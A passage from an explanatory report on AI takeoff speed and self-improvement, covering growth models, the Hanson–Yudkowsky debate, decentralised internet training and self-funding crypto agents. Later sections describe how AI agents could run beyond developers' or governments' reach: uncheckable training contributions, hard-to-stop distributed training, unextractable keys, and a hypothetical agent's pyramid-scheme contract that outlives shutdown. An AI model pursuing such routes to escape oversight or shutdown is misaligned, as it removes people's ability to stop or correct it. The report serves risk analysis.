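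Measures of ability show faster progress, but they differ on how much faster. According to Chan and colleagues, the length of task that AI can complete on METR's tests doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They note that if the recent trend continued, AI could complete projects of several months by mid-2028. In April 2026, Mythos Preview managed three-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. If that length doubled every three months, it would reach about seven months of full-time work by mid-2028. At the older rate, it would reach only about a week.

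The change of trend in 2024 is poor evidence that fooming has begun. It came before the coding agents of 2025, and in METR's trial in early 2025 developers were slower with AI than without it. AI probably contributed too little to research at the time to have caused the change. The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows less sign of a recent break than Anthropic's own index does. A takeoff under any of the definitions should eventually show up on both indexes, because it would reach far beyond coding.

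Smooth curves like these support Christiano's expectation of visible precursors, but they don't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how far along the curve the dangerous abilities lie. One commenter on Alexander's article noted that when the GPT models first appeared, their accuracy at predicting text had mostly followed an existing trend. Another replied that the trend had given no indication of when the models would become useful.

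### What depends on speed

The slower the takeoff, the more people can learn from weaker systems before they face stronger ones. Researchers can then test AIs slightly below the human level, see how their safety methods fail and fix them, whereas in a sudden takeoff the methods have to work the first time. Chan and colleagues add that governments would have to prepare their responses to a sudden takeoff in advance, because progress would be too fast for normal policymaking. Some defences can't speed up as much as the threats they protect against. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

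Oversight also suffers as people do less of the research, since they lose the chance to spot problems and the skill to fix them. An AI with harmful goals could then pass them on to its successors. A state might also turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one within months, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first. However, how far one company or country could pull ahead depends on more than speed. Chan and colleagues also write that the danger could be smaller if AI surpasses people in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, or if it speeds up safety research.

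A slower takeoff is not necessarily safe. One reader of the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate argued that it could bring many powerful systems in quick succession, each upsetting the plans people had made for the last. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case for developing advanced AI soon but gradually, which it describes as an assumption of OpenAI's strategy. That combination is less likely in Davidson's model. If human-level AI is easy enough to arrive soon, the distance left to cover is shorter, and developers can cover much of it by using more of the world's chips for one training run.

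## One system, one company or a whole industry

A self-improvement loop could run inside one machine, inside one company, or across a whole industry whose members learn from each other. The same growth equations apply in each case, but a project that improves far faster than the rest could dominate everyone else, whereas an industry that speeds up together would still contain rivals. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on which of these to expect. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly, but Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away from the world and Hanson expected many to improve together.

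### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky's book opens with Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool. Toolmakers use tools, so better tools can help them make still better ones. Hanson counts at most three times in human history when a burst of such mutual improvement changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to produce another burst alone. It will keep its best tools to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan has even a tiny chance of working.

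The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have made much difference. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

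Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop lacked recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round. He thought human brains had enough of it to take over the planet. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier wins any more than human teams of toolmakers do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the theory. Hanson had listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next more likely. It tends to be smaller if rivals can see what the leader is doing, supply some of its inputs, or build to the same standards. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking to others. Yudkowsky accepted all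 of Hanson's factors and added some of his own, so their disagreement was about which factors would apply to AI.

### Can AIs share what they learn?

Yudkowsky expected very little progress to spread from one AI project to another. In 2008 researchers were building AI in many incompatible ways, and he found it hard to imagine two of these systems trading what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concepts, so they would in effect think in different languages. Improvements to an AI's design would be just as hard to pass on. An AI that found a better way to think would therefore keep the benefit to itself, along with the further gains that built on it.

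Hanson thought the variety of AI designs was a sign of a young field. New technologies usually start in many styles and then converge on one, as cars did after the steam-powered versions. Once AI developers settled on a common design, they could copy each other's improvements and share what their systems had learned.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checked the debate's predictions about 15 years later and found that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. He did clearly better on whether AI systems would share improvements. Most leading systems now use the Transformer, so an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images without much difficulty, and they can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. People still do nearly all of this sharing, rather than AIs, but it spreads the gains.

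Hanson was also closer to right about compute. Yudkowsky guessed that the right algorithms could run a mind about as smart as a human on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But AI advanced largely because developers used old methods on much more hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current boom in 2012, worked so well mainly because it was unusually large and its designers trained it on graphics chips.

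Yudkowsky's prediction about Cyc, a database of facts about the world that people enter by hand, held up better than Hanson's. Hanson considered Cyc promising because he thought AI mainly lacked knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance of working. Today's models do depend on an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they learn it from text and don't use Cyc. Yudkowsky was also right to expect AI before computer copies of human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first.

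These results are better evidence about the two positions' premises than about their conclusions. A future AI that redesigned itself could still become too unusual to share anything with other systems. Most of the measured gain in algorithms came from a few inventions, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on key insights. But Google's researchers published the most important of these, the Transformer, in 2017, and competitors adopted it.

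Leading companies are now more secretive. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's 2026 assessment partly because it would have shown other developers how to go faster. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is lower when the analysis includes other companies' models. That might mean Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, but one estimate with a wide margin of error isn't enough to establish this.

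The version with a tiny team is now the least likely. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of it, in which a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then find one big innovation in software design. AI companies now spend on the scale of national space programmes, so a company that pulled away would probably already be one of the largest.

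### Software, chips and factories

AI can improve the software it runs on, improve the design of chips, or increase the number of chips that factories produce. Each of these could lead to better AI, creating a feedback loop, but a round of improvement takes much longer in some loops than in others. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

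| Loop | What AI improves | What each round has to wait for | Odds that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Experiments and training runs | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | Testing and manufacturing the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories and power supplies | About 80% |

The slowest feedback loop, producing more chips, is the most likely to sustain itself. Software improves only if researchers keep finding new ideas, and the estimated return to software research is near 1, the borderline for accelerating progress. Chip research has had much higher returns. Producing more chips requires no new ideas, since a second identical factory doubles output. If AI and robots could build and run the factories, and materials didn't run short, the number of chips could grow exponentially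 with today's technology, and better technology would make it grow faster.

The length of a loop also affects who benefits. A company can run the software loop with chips it already has, while making new chips and building factories depends on specialised suppliers in several countries. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, and one that uses all three loops to spread it across many countries and industries. An explosion of the second kind might start more gradually, but it could still become very fast, even if the software loop had already run out of improvements.

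### How loops in several sectors add up

Progress in one sector can also speed up research in another. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software gives chip designers better AI assistants. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model the economy as a network of sectors that help each other in this way in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, automating research strengthens both this technological feedback between research sectors and an economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research and more chips. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would alone.

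If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, a share of only 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth in the model. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another 5 per cent would remove the limit on the growth rate altogether. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary goods production, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than returns elsewhere.

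The 13 per cent figure probably makes the threshold look too easy to reach. The formula assumes that more AI work can always make up for a fixed amount of human work, which rules out the bottlenecks described earlier. With bottlenecks, growth stays explosive only if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Narrowly crossing the threshold could also take decades to have a visible effect, as in the single-loop equation. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years, but that simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks.

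### The revenue loop

The economic feedback can also run through one company. A better model earns more money, which buys more chips, which help produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in their equations can mean either the whole economy's output or a single AI firm's revenue. They think it is self-evident that the feedback within firms is already happening. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, largely because companies expect more compute to produce better models.

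Cunningham and colleagues add up three effects of a 1 per cent rise in AI ability and compare the total with 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better AI researchers raise the next model's ability by 0.5 per cent. The better model also brings in 0.6 per cent more revenue, which pays for 0.6 per cent more chips of every kind. If each extra 1 per cent of training compute raises ability by 0.5 per cent, the new training chips add 0.3 per cent. If chips for experiments and AI researchers eventually have the same effect, they add another 0.3 per cent. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates, although the research loop supplies less than half of that total. With only 0.4 per cent more revenue, the total would be 0.9 and the acceleration would fade.

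The part that runs through training compute doesn't require AI to do any research. If it were strong enough by itself, AI abilities could keep accelerating while people developed all the models. That acceleration would be self-sustaining, but it wouldn't be fooming, because in fooming AI's own work has to drive the acceleration.

The calculation also assumes that the company can buy more chips without pushing up their price. That is reasonable for one buyer, but if every AI company tries it at once, they bid against each other for a limited supply. One company could then have a revenue loop above 1 because it was taking chips from its rivals, while the industry as a whole was not accelerating. The loop would favour the leader, as Yudkowsky's picture requires, but because of money rather than a brilliant design. The industry-wide loop can't run faster than suppliers can add factories and power.

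### When improvements spread between companies

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens when companies benefit from each other's research. He starts with a single developer, whose loop has a reproduction number

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and *σ* (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. *R* works like the loop gain, with the threshold at 1.

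Suppose a small gain in ability could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit reaches the next model. The same gain makes the next improvement 2 per cent harder to find. R is then 3 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.9. If the company speeds up code review and testing so that 80 per cent of the benefit reaches the next model, R rises to 1.2 with the same AI.

The length of a round limits the speed of growth, as with any loop gain. If improvements take half a year to lead to better research and R stays at 1.2, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however much money the company spends.

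To model several developers, Burtsev replaces R with a matrix, a table of how much each developer's improvement leads to further improvement at that developer and at each of the others. The industry's reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which total improvement eventually multiplies each round.

In a hypothetical example with two companies, North and South, each unit of improvement at one company leads, in the next round, to 0.8 of a unit at the same company and 0.3 of a unit at the other. North starts with one unit of improvement, and South starts with none.

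| Round | North without sharing | North with sharing | South with sharing | Total with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

Neither company could sustain the process alone, because 0.8 is below 1. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above 1 because, as with the two kinds of efficiency earlier, the product of the transfers (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) exceeds the product of the shortfalls (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). North's own gains would still shrink for three rounds before they began to grow.

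Many weak links between companies can be enough to cross the threshold. If ten companies each have an internal figure of 0.8 and pass 0.03 to each of the other nine, the total is 0.8 + 9 × 0.03 = 1.07, which is above 1.

The transfers can also be unequal. Suppose a leading company has an internal figure of 0.9 and the researchers outside it have 0.5. The company gains 0.2 from their work and they gain 0.4 from its work, so the reproduction number is about 1.05. If the company publishes less, so that outsiders gain only 0.2, the number drops to about 0.98. Secrecy has pushed the system below the threshold, even though the company's internal loop is as strong as before.

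Burtsev also simulates three ways of organising AI development. He measures the years from 2026 until the fastest developer reaches human-level AI and then superintelligence, and compares the results with those for a single developer whose R rises only slightly above 1.

| Scenario | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
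| Closed companies that share little | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open field with strong sharing | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition with more spending but slow sharing | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The open field has the shortest gap, although Burtsev gives it 20 per cent less research effort than the closed companies and no member above 1. He chose all the numbers, including the positions of human-level AI and superintelligence on his scale, to illustrate the mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts. A different assumption about how much companies learn from each other could reverse the order. Companies that can't keep their discoveries to themselves might also cut their research by far more than 20 per cent.

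### Fooming without a single self-improving machine

If sharing is strong enough, fooming wouldn't need a seed AI or a company that had automated its own research. Thousands of AI copies in different companies could each improve some part of the next generation of models, while people shared the results. This is close to the collective foom that Hanson thought more plausible than a local one. Growth could also be fast without one system dominating. In the example, North and South are gaining equally after ten rounds, although North made the original improvement.

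Such a process would be easy to miss, because each of the ten companies in the earlier example is below the threshold on its own. METR's 2026 assessment covered only Anthropic, so it couldn't show how much Anthropic and other developers gain from each other's work. Burtsev lists these transfers among the quantities that researchers need to measure. Stopping one company might not be enough, because the reproduction number for the remaining nine would be 0.8 + 8 × 0.03 = 1.04, still above 1.

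However, a network just above the threshold would improve slowly. At the start of Burtsev's global competition scenario, the reproduction number is about 1.15 and improvements take a year to spread. If those figures stayed fixed, the effects of an improvement could double only about every five years. Industry-wide fooming would need much stronger or much faster links. Methods may take months to spread from one company to another through published papers and departing staff. Anyone can copy an open-weight model in hours, but the best ones lag behind the leading companies' own models.

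## Self-improvement on decentralised computing networks

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could try to start a self-improvement loop outside the leading companies, using machines scattered across the internet. They would need weights good enough to do AI research, compute to run copies of the model, and more compute to train a successor. The training machines would need fast enough links to work together. If strangers owned those machines, the organisers would also need a way to check the machines' work. By late 2026, small companies had shown that they could train at least modest models despite slow links and unreliable strangers. But their largest finished run used only about a thousandth of the compute that a leading company used in 2025.

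### Running copies is easy to spread

Copies of a trained model hardly need to communicate, because each can work on its own question and send back an answer. A thousand words of text take up only about 6 kilobytes, which a home internet connection can carry. Copies doing AI research can therefore run at many sites, as long as each site has enough chips to hold the model.

Prime Intellect, a company that sells compute and tools for training AI, has tried something similar on its own service. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's coding agent rewrote its own program in two weeks by directing more than 2,000 agents, which ran on the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and used over 200 billion tokens (word fragments). The company says the new version is faster and uses fewer resources than most similar programs. But the rewrite didn't make the agent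 more intelligent, because GLM-5.3 itself didn't change.

Copies can also do much of the work in the later stage of training, when a model attempts problems and a checker marks them. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), more than 800 machines took part in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. They could work from slightly outdated weights, so they didn't have to wait for each update. The company Nous Research says its Hermes 4.3 model scored higher on a set of tests when its later training was spread over 24 machines or clusters across the internet than when that training was conventional. If that holds up, decentralising this stage does little harm to a model's performance. But later training needs a good model to start from, and INTELLECT-2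 started from one that Prime Intellect hadn't built.

### Training a new model over slow links

Training a model from scratch takes far more communication. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups average their adjustments to keep the copies identical. For a model with 72 billion parameters at 4 bytes each, one set of adjustments is 288 gigabytes, which takes about 38 minutes to send over a link that carries 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second. Links inside a data centre are 100 to 1,000 times as fast, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet.

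The main remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, participants start from the same weights and each trains alone for many steps. Each then calculates how much every weight has changed. The participants average these changes, apply the result to the shared starting weights, and begin the next round from there. If a weight starts at 1.00 and reaches 1.06 on one machine and 1.02 on another, both restart from 1.04. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that models turn out much better if some momentum carries over between rounds than if each round uses a plain average.

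The participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet in this way. Each participant divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits and its position took 12, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so it eventually sent small changes that kept recurring.

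In that run, participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, between exchanges. The table shows why both remedies matter. It counts only the time one participant needs to send its own changes at 1 gigabit a second.

| When participants exchange | Data sent | Training time before each exchange | Sending time | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, uncompressed | 288 GB | 40 seconds | 38 minutes | 2% |
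| Every 30 steps, uncompressed | 288 GB | 20 minutes | 38 minutes | 34% |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 20 minutes | 16 seconds | 99% |

Each participant must also download everyone else's changes, which total nearly 40 gigabytes with 20 participants. At the same speed, this takes about five minutes, which still leaves four-fifths of the time for training. Lidin and colleagues report a wait of only 70 seconds, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of at most 110. That looks too short, because uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits a second takes more than two minutes. Probably either the links were faster than stated or some of the transfer overlapped with training.

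Training is also less effective when participants exchange updates rarely. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, this meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together rent for about 50 dollars an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz works at Macrocosmos, a competitor that splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Each participant there needs only one older chip, at about 1.25 dollars an hour. But the machines must communicate on every batch of text, so this method also needs strong compression. Cruz's team compressed each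 transfer 64-fold.

### Checking strangers' work

A network that pays people to train a model has to check that they do the work. *DeRelayL* (2026) criticises an earlier design that paid participants without this check, because they would tend to take the reward and skip the training.

Participants' work can be checked without repeating it. For Covenant-72B, a validator program measured how well the model predicted a small sample of text, applied one participant's changes, and measured again. If the predictions improved, the changes were probably useful. The validator also compared the improvement on text it had assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Honest training should help more with the assigned text, so a participant whose changes helped more with the other text got a negative score, as someone who copied another participant's changes probably would. Participants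 rescaled unusually large changes so that nobody could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted changes in a typical round, and the model used those of about 17.

This check only measures how well the model predicts text, so it wouldn't catch a submitted change that improves prediction while also teaching the model something harmful. Strangers' research would also be much harder to check than their training. To find out whether a proposed training method works, the network would have to train models with it, which uses the compute it is short of.

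### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main runs for which developers have published details. The compute estimates are based on six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, scaled so that Covenant-72B equals 100.

| Run | Developer | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Compute | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 13 | Approved participants |
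| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 61 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 100 | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 5 | Anyone with the hardware |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.1 | Its developer, on rented chips |

On the same scale, xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, would be at about 100,000, since Epoch AI estimates that it used about a thousand times as much compute as the largest decentralised runs at the time.

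Covenant-72B, the strongest result, answered 67 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. This was slightly more than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text. Consilience scored 24 per cent, about what guessing would produce. However, LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark described Covenant-72B as a standard model that people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but that is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

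Parameter count alone is a poor measure of what these runs achieved. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days and calls the run a test of whether the system works. At the run's average speed, reaching a trillion tokens would have taken more than three years. 0G Labs (2026) claims a larger run, of 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. But 0G describes that project as a training framework, in contrast to Covenant-72B, a model people can download. 0G began an open retraining only in March 2026.

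Pluralis-8B is small, but it came closest to being trained on ordinary people's computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each unit of compute produced 63 per cent as much training as it would have in a data centre, and the resulting model was nearly as good as one trained in a single place for comparison.

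### Can the networks catch up?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies' runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips.

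Past projects suggest how many chips decentralised networks could gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was the largest project of its kind. Training for 100 days at its peak speed would use about 40 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's machines are worth about 30 billion dollars, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run about 6,000 times as large as Covenant-72B. Epoch's estimate of how much larger the networks could become therefore ranges from 30-fold to 3,000-fold. The upper end seems optimistic, since people buy Bitcoin machines because the network pays them to.

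Growth also seems to have stalled in 2026. Covenant-72B was already under way when Epoch published its estimate, and Pluralis-8B used only about a twentieth as much compute. Covenant AI then left Bittensor, the blockchain network where it had trained its model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the ambitious plans of Teutonic, the project that took over. By August, Teutonic had released a 10-billion-parameter model, and the starting version of its 110-billion-parameter model still had random weights, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. Meanwhile, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive donated chips to Marin, an open project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that will use about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

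Large companies can also use the new methods, so the methods won't necessarily narrow the gap. Google DeepMind simulated a run on 2.4 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 13 seconds. Conventional training spent only 40 per cent of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the broken chips. When the chips worked in 16 groups that didn't wait for each other, the figure rose to 86 per cent.

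### The growth condition for a small network

In the growth equation, a fixed stock of compute affects how fast AI researchers make progress, but not whether that progress speeds up. A small network and a giant company with the same AI would therefore be on the same side of the threshold, but the network would progress much more slowly.

In the table, the company has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the earlier case in which growth speeds up. The network starts with the same AI and a thousandth of the company's compute.

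| Who runs the AI researchers | Growth in compute | Years until A is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4.5 |
| Company | 5-fold a year | 1.7 |
| Network | None | 286 |
| Network | 20-fold a year, stopping at 30 times the start | 38 |
| Network | 20-fold a year, stopping at 3,000 times the start | 4.5 |

The network starts 63 times slower than the company, since the growth rate is proportional to compute to the power λ, and 1,000^0.6 is about 63. It can keep up with a company that buys no chips only if its own compute grows by about as much as Epoch's highest estimate. The calculation favours the network because it omits the compute needed for experiments, which would also be scarce, and the losses from training over the internet. It also omits the time each round takes. Covenant-72B took about six months, from September 2025 to March 2026, so a network that trained each successor the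 same way would complete about two rounds a year.

A network can get better AI much sooner by downloading new open-weight models as companies release them than by training its own. Its abilities then depend on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best private ones. This wouldn't be fooming on the network, because the gains would come from the companies' research and the network's own self-improvement loop would add little. The network would also fall further behind if progress accelerated. A six-month lag is half a year of progress at today's pace, but it would be equivalent to five years of progress at that pace if the companies progressed ten times as fast. If the companies stopped releasing weights, the network would have to train any better models itself.

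### Does decentralisation make fooming safer?

Some supporters of decentralised AI hope it will stop any single company or state from dominating the rest. Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) calls independent contributors a third competitor to the United States and China, and claims that every major objection to decentralised training has fallen. Its main examples, Pluralis-8B and a 72-billion-parameter model, don't support that claim. It also says that thousands of chips trained the Pluralis model, whereas Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributors.

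Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more careful case to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, he said, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, if two AIs start at 1 and 1.2 and follow the hyperbola from this report's first table, they reach 5 and 30 after four years, so a 20 per cent lead becomes sixfold. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that multiplies compute a hundredfold, which would let whoever found it first take over.

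This argument explains why someone might fear a single winner, but it also suggests that decentralisation would be a weak defence. A network that starts with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would fall further behind under faster-than-exponential growth, unless their improvements spread to it quickly. Buterin doesn't rely on decentralisation alone. His philosophy, d/acc, favours speeding up defensive technologies in particular, and Bitcoinist reports that he also supports liability rules and regulatory safeguards. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* quotes his warning that AI done wrong creates "independent self-replicating intelligent life". He prefers AI that extends what people can do. In 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement to advance technology as fast as possible, about who should control AI's acceleration.

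People who work on regulating AI have the opposite worry, that decentralised training would be too hard to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that rules are easier to enforce at large data centres, which are easy to find and owned by few companies. A government that wanted to halt a runaway process could order a company to switch off its chips, but it would struggle to find thousands of volunteers in many countries. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training puts models below a certain size out of reach of rules that depend on large data centres. This concern doesn't apply when one company trains a model across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes such a run across a dozen sites, which a government could still stop by dealing with a single owner.

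Today's decentralised networks still have central points of control. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged model updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a single program decided which machines could join Pluralis-8B. When his team left Bittensor, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused it of "decentralisation theatre" and said that one of its co-founders had far more control than the public believed. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted that nobody had independently confirmed this. These central points make it easier for someone to take control of a network, but they also give a government somewhere to intervene.

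*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes ways to train and run a model without anyone ever holding all its weights. This would prevent a thief or a dominant company from simply copying the model, but it could also leave no one able to inspect the model or hand it over.

Even if a government stopped the training of new models, people could still run existing ones. Covenant AI has published its model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Closing the large data centres could leave many AI systems doing research elsewhere. But it would also cut off the supply of better open-weight models, and the remaining networks would have to train successors on their own much smaller stock of chips.

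## Self-funding AI agents and cryptocurrency

Many decentralised networks take payment in cryptocurrency, which a program can own and spend without a bank account. An AI agent that earned enough of it could rent its own chips, start copies of itself and keep running after its developer lost interest. That would remove one obstacle to fooming outside the large companies, because nobody would have to fund the agent's self-improvement. But the agent would also have to do research that leads to a better model, and the agents people have built so far have spent their money on staying online.

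### Money that software can hold

A cryptocurrency is money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. A person or program needs two long numbers, called keys, to own some. The public key determines the address that receives payments, and the private key authorises payments from it. A wallet is the software that stores the private key. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically once someone meets its conditions. Trusted hardware is a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't look into. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an agent running on trusted hardware can create keys that nobody, including the person who launched it, can extract.

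Agents can also spend money through the ordinary financial system, using services from Visa, Mastercard and others that let them buy things on their owners' behalf. Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that this is much safer than giving agents cryptocurrency, because a bank or payment company can intervene. The table summarises the differences.

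| | Bank or card payments | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | The provider checks who the customer is | A person or program generates a pair of keys |
| Stopping a payment | The provider can refuse it or freeze the account | Nobody can, unless the money passes through an exchange or the coin's issuer can freeze it |
| Undoing a payment | Often possible | Almost never possible |
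| Dealing with a stranger | Courts can enforce an agreement | A smart contract pays automatically |

Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from these differences. The first is autonomy, meaning that nobody may be able to stop an agent's payments or undo their effects. The second is anonymity, because investigators may be unable to tell which agent made a payment, or whether an agent made it. The third is automaticity, which makes it easier for an agent to hire strangers or buy compute from them, since they don't have to trust it to pay. In the paper's main example, someone tells an agent to increase its holdings, and it writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The contract could go on taking victims' money even after the agent was shut down.

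These properties are weaker in practice than in principle, as Marino and Juels acknowledge. The ledger is public, and many exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money must identify their customers. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain* that agents pay mainly in stablecoins, which are designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze them. Most agents also have spending limits and a list of permitted actions. An agent could avoid some of these controls by holding Bitcoin, but it would then have to pay its bills in a currency whose value swings from week to week.

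Irreversible payments can hurt the agent too. Noda's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* describes a trading agent that sent tokens worth $441,000 to a stranger who had asked for $310. The account is weak evidence because it appears on the blog of a company that sells blockchain services, but no bank could have reversed such a payment.

### The budget of a self-funding agent

An agent can fund itself if its expected income at least covers its running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists five of these costs: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can matter most. For example, if a freelance job pays 50 dollars, each attempt costs the agent 2 dollars, and clients accept 2.5 per cent of its attempts, it earns an average of 1.25 dollars per attempt, so it loses 75 cents. It needs a success rate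 of 4 per cent to break even.

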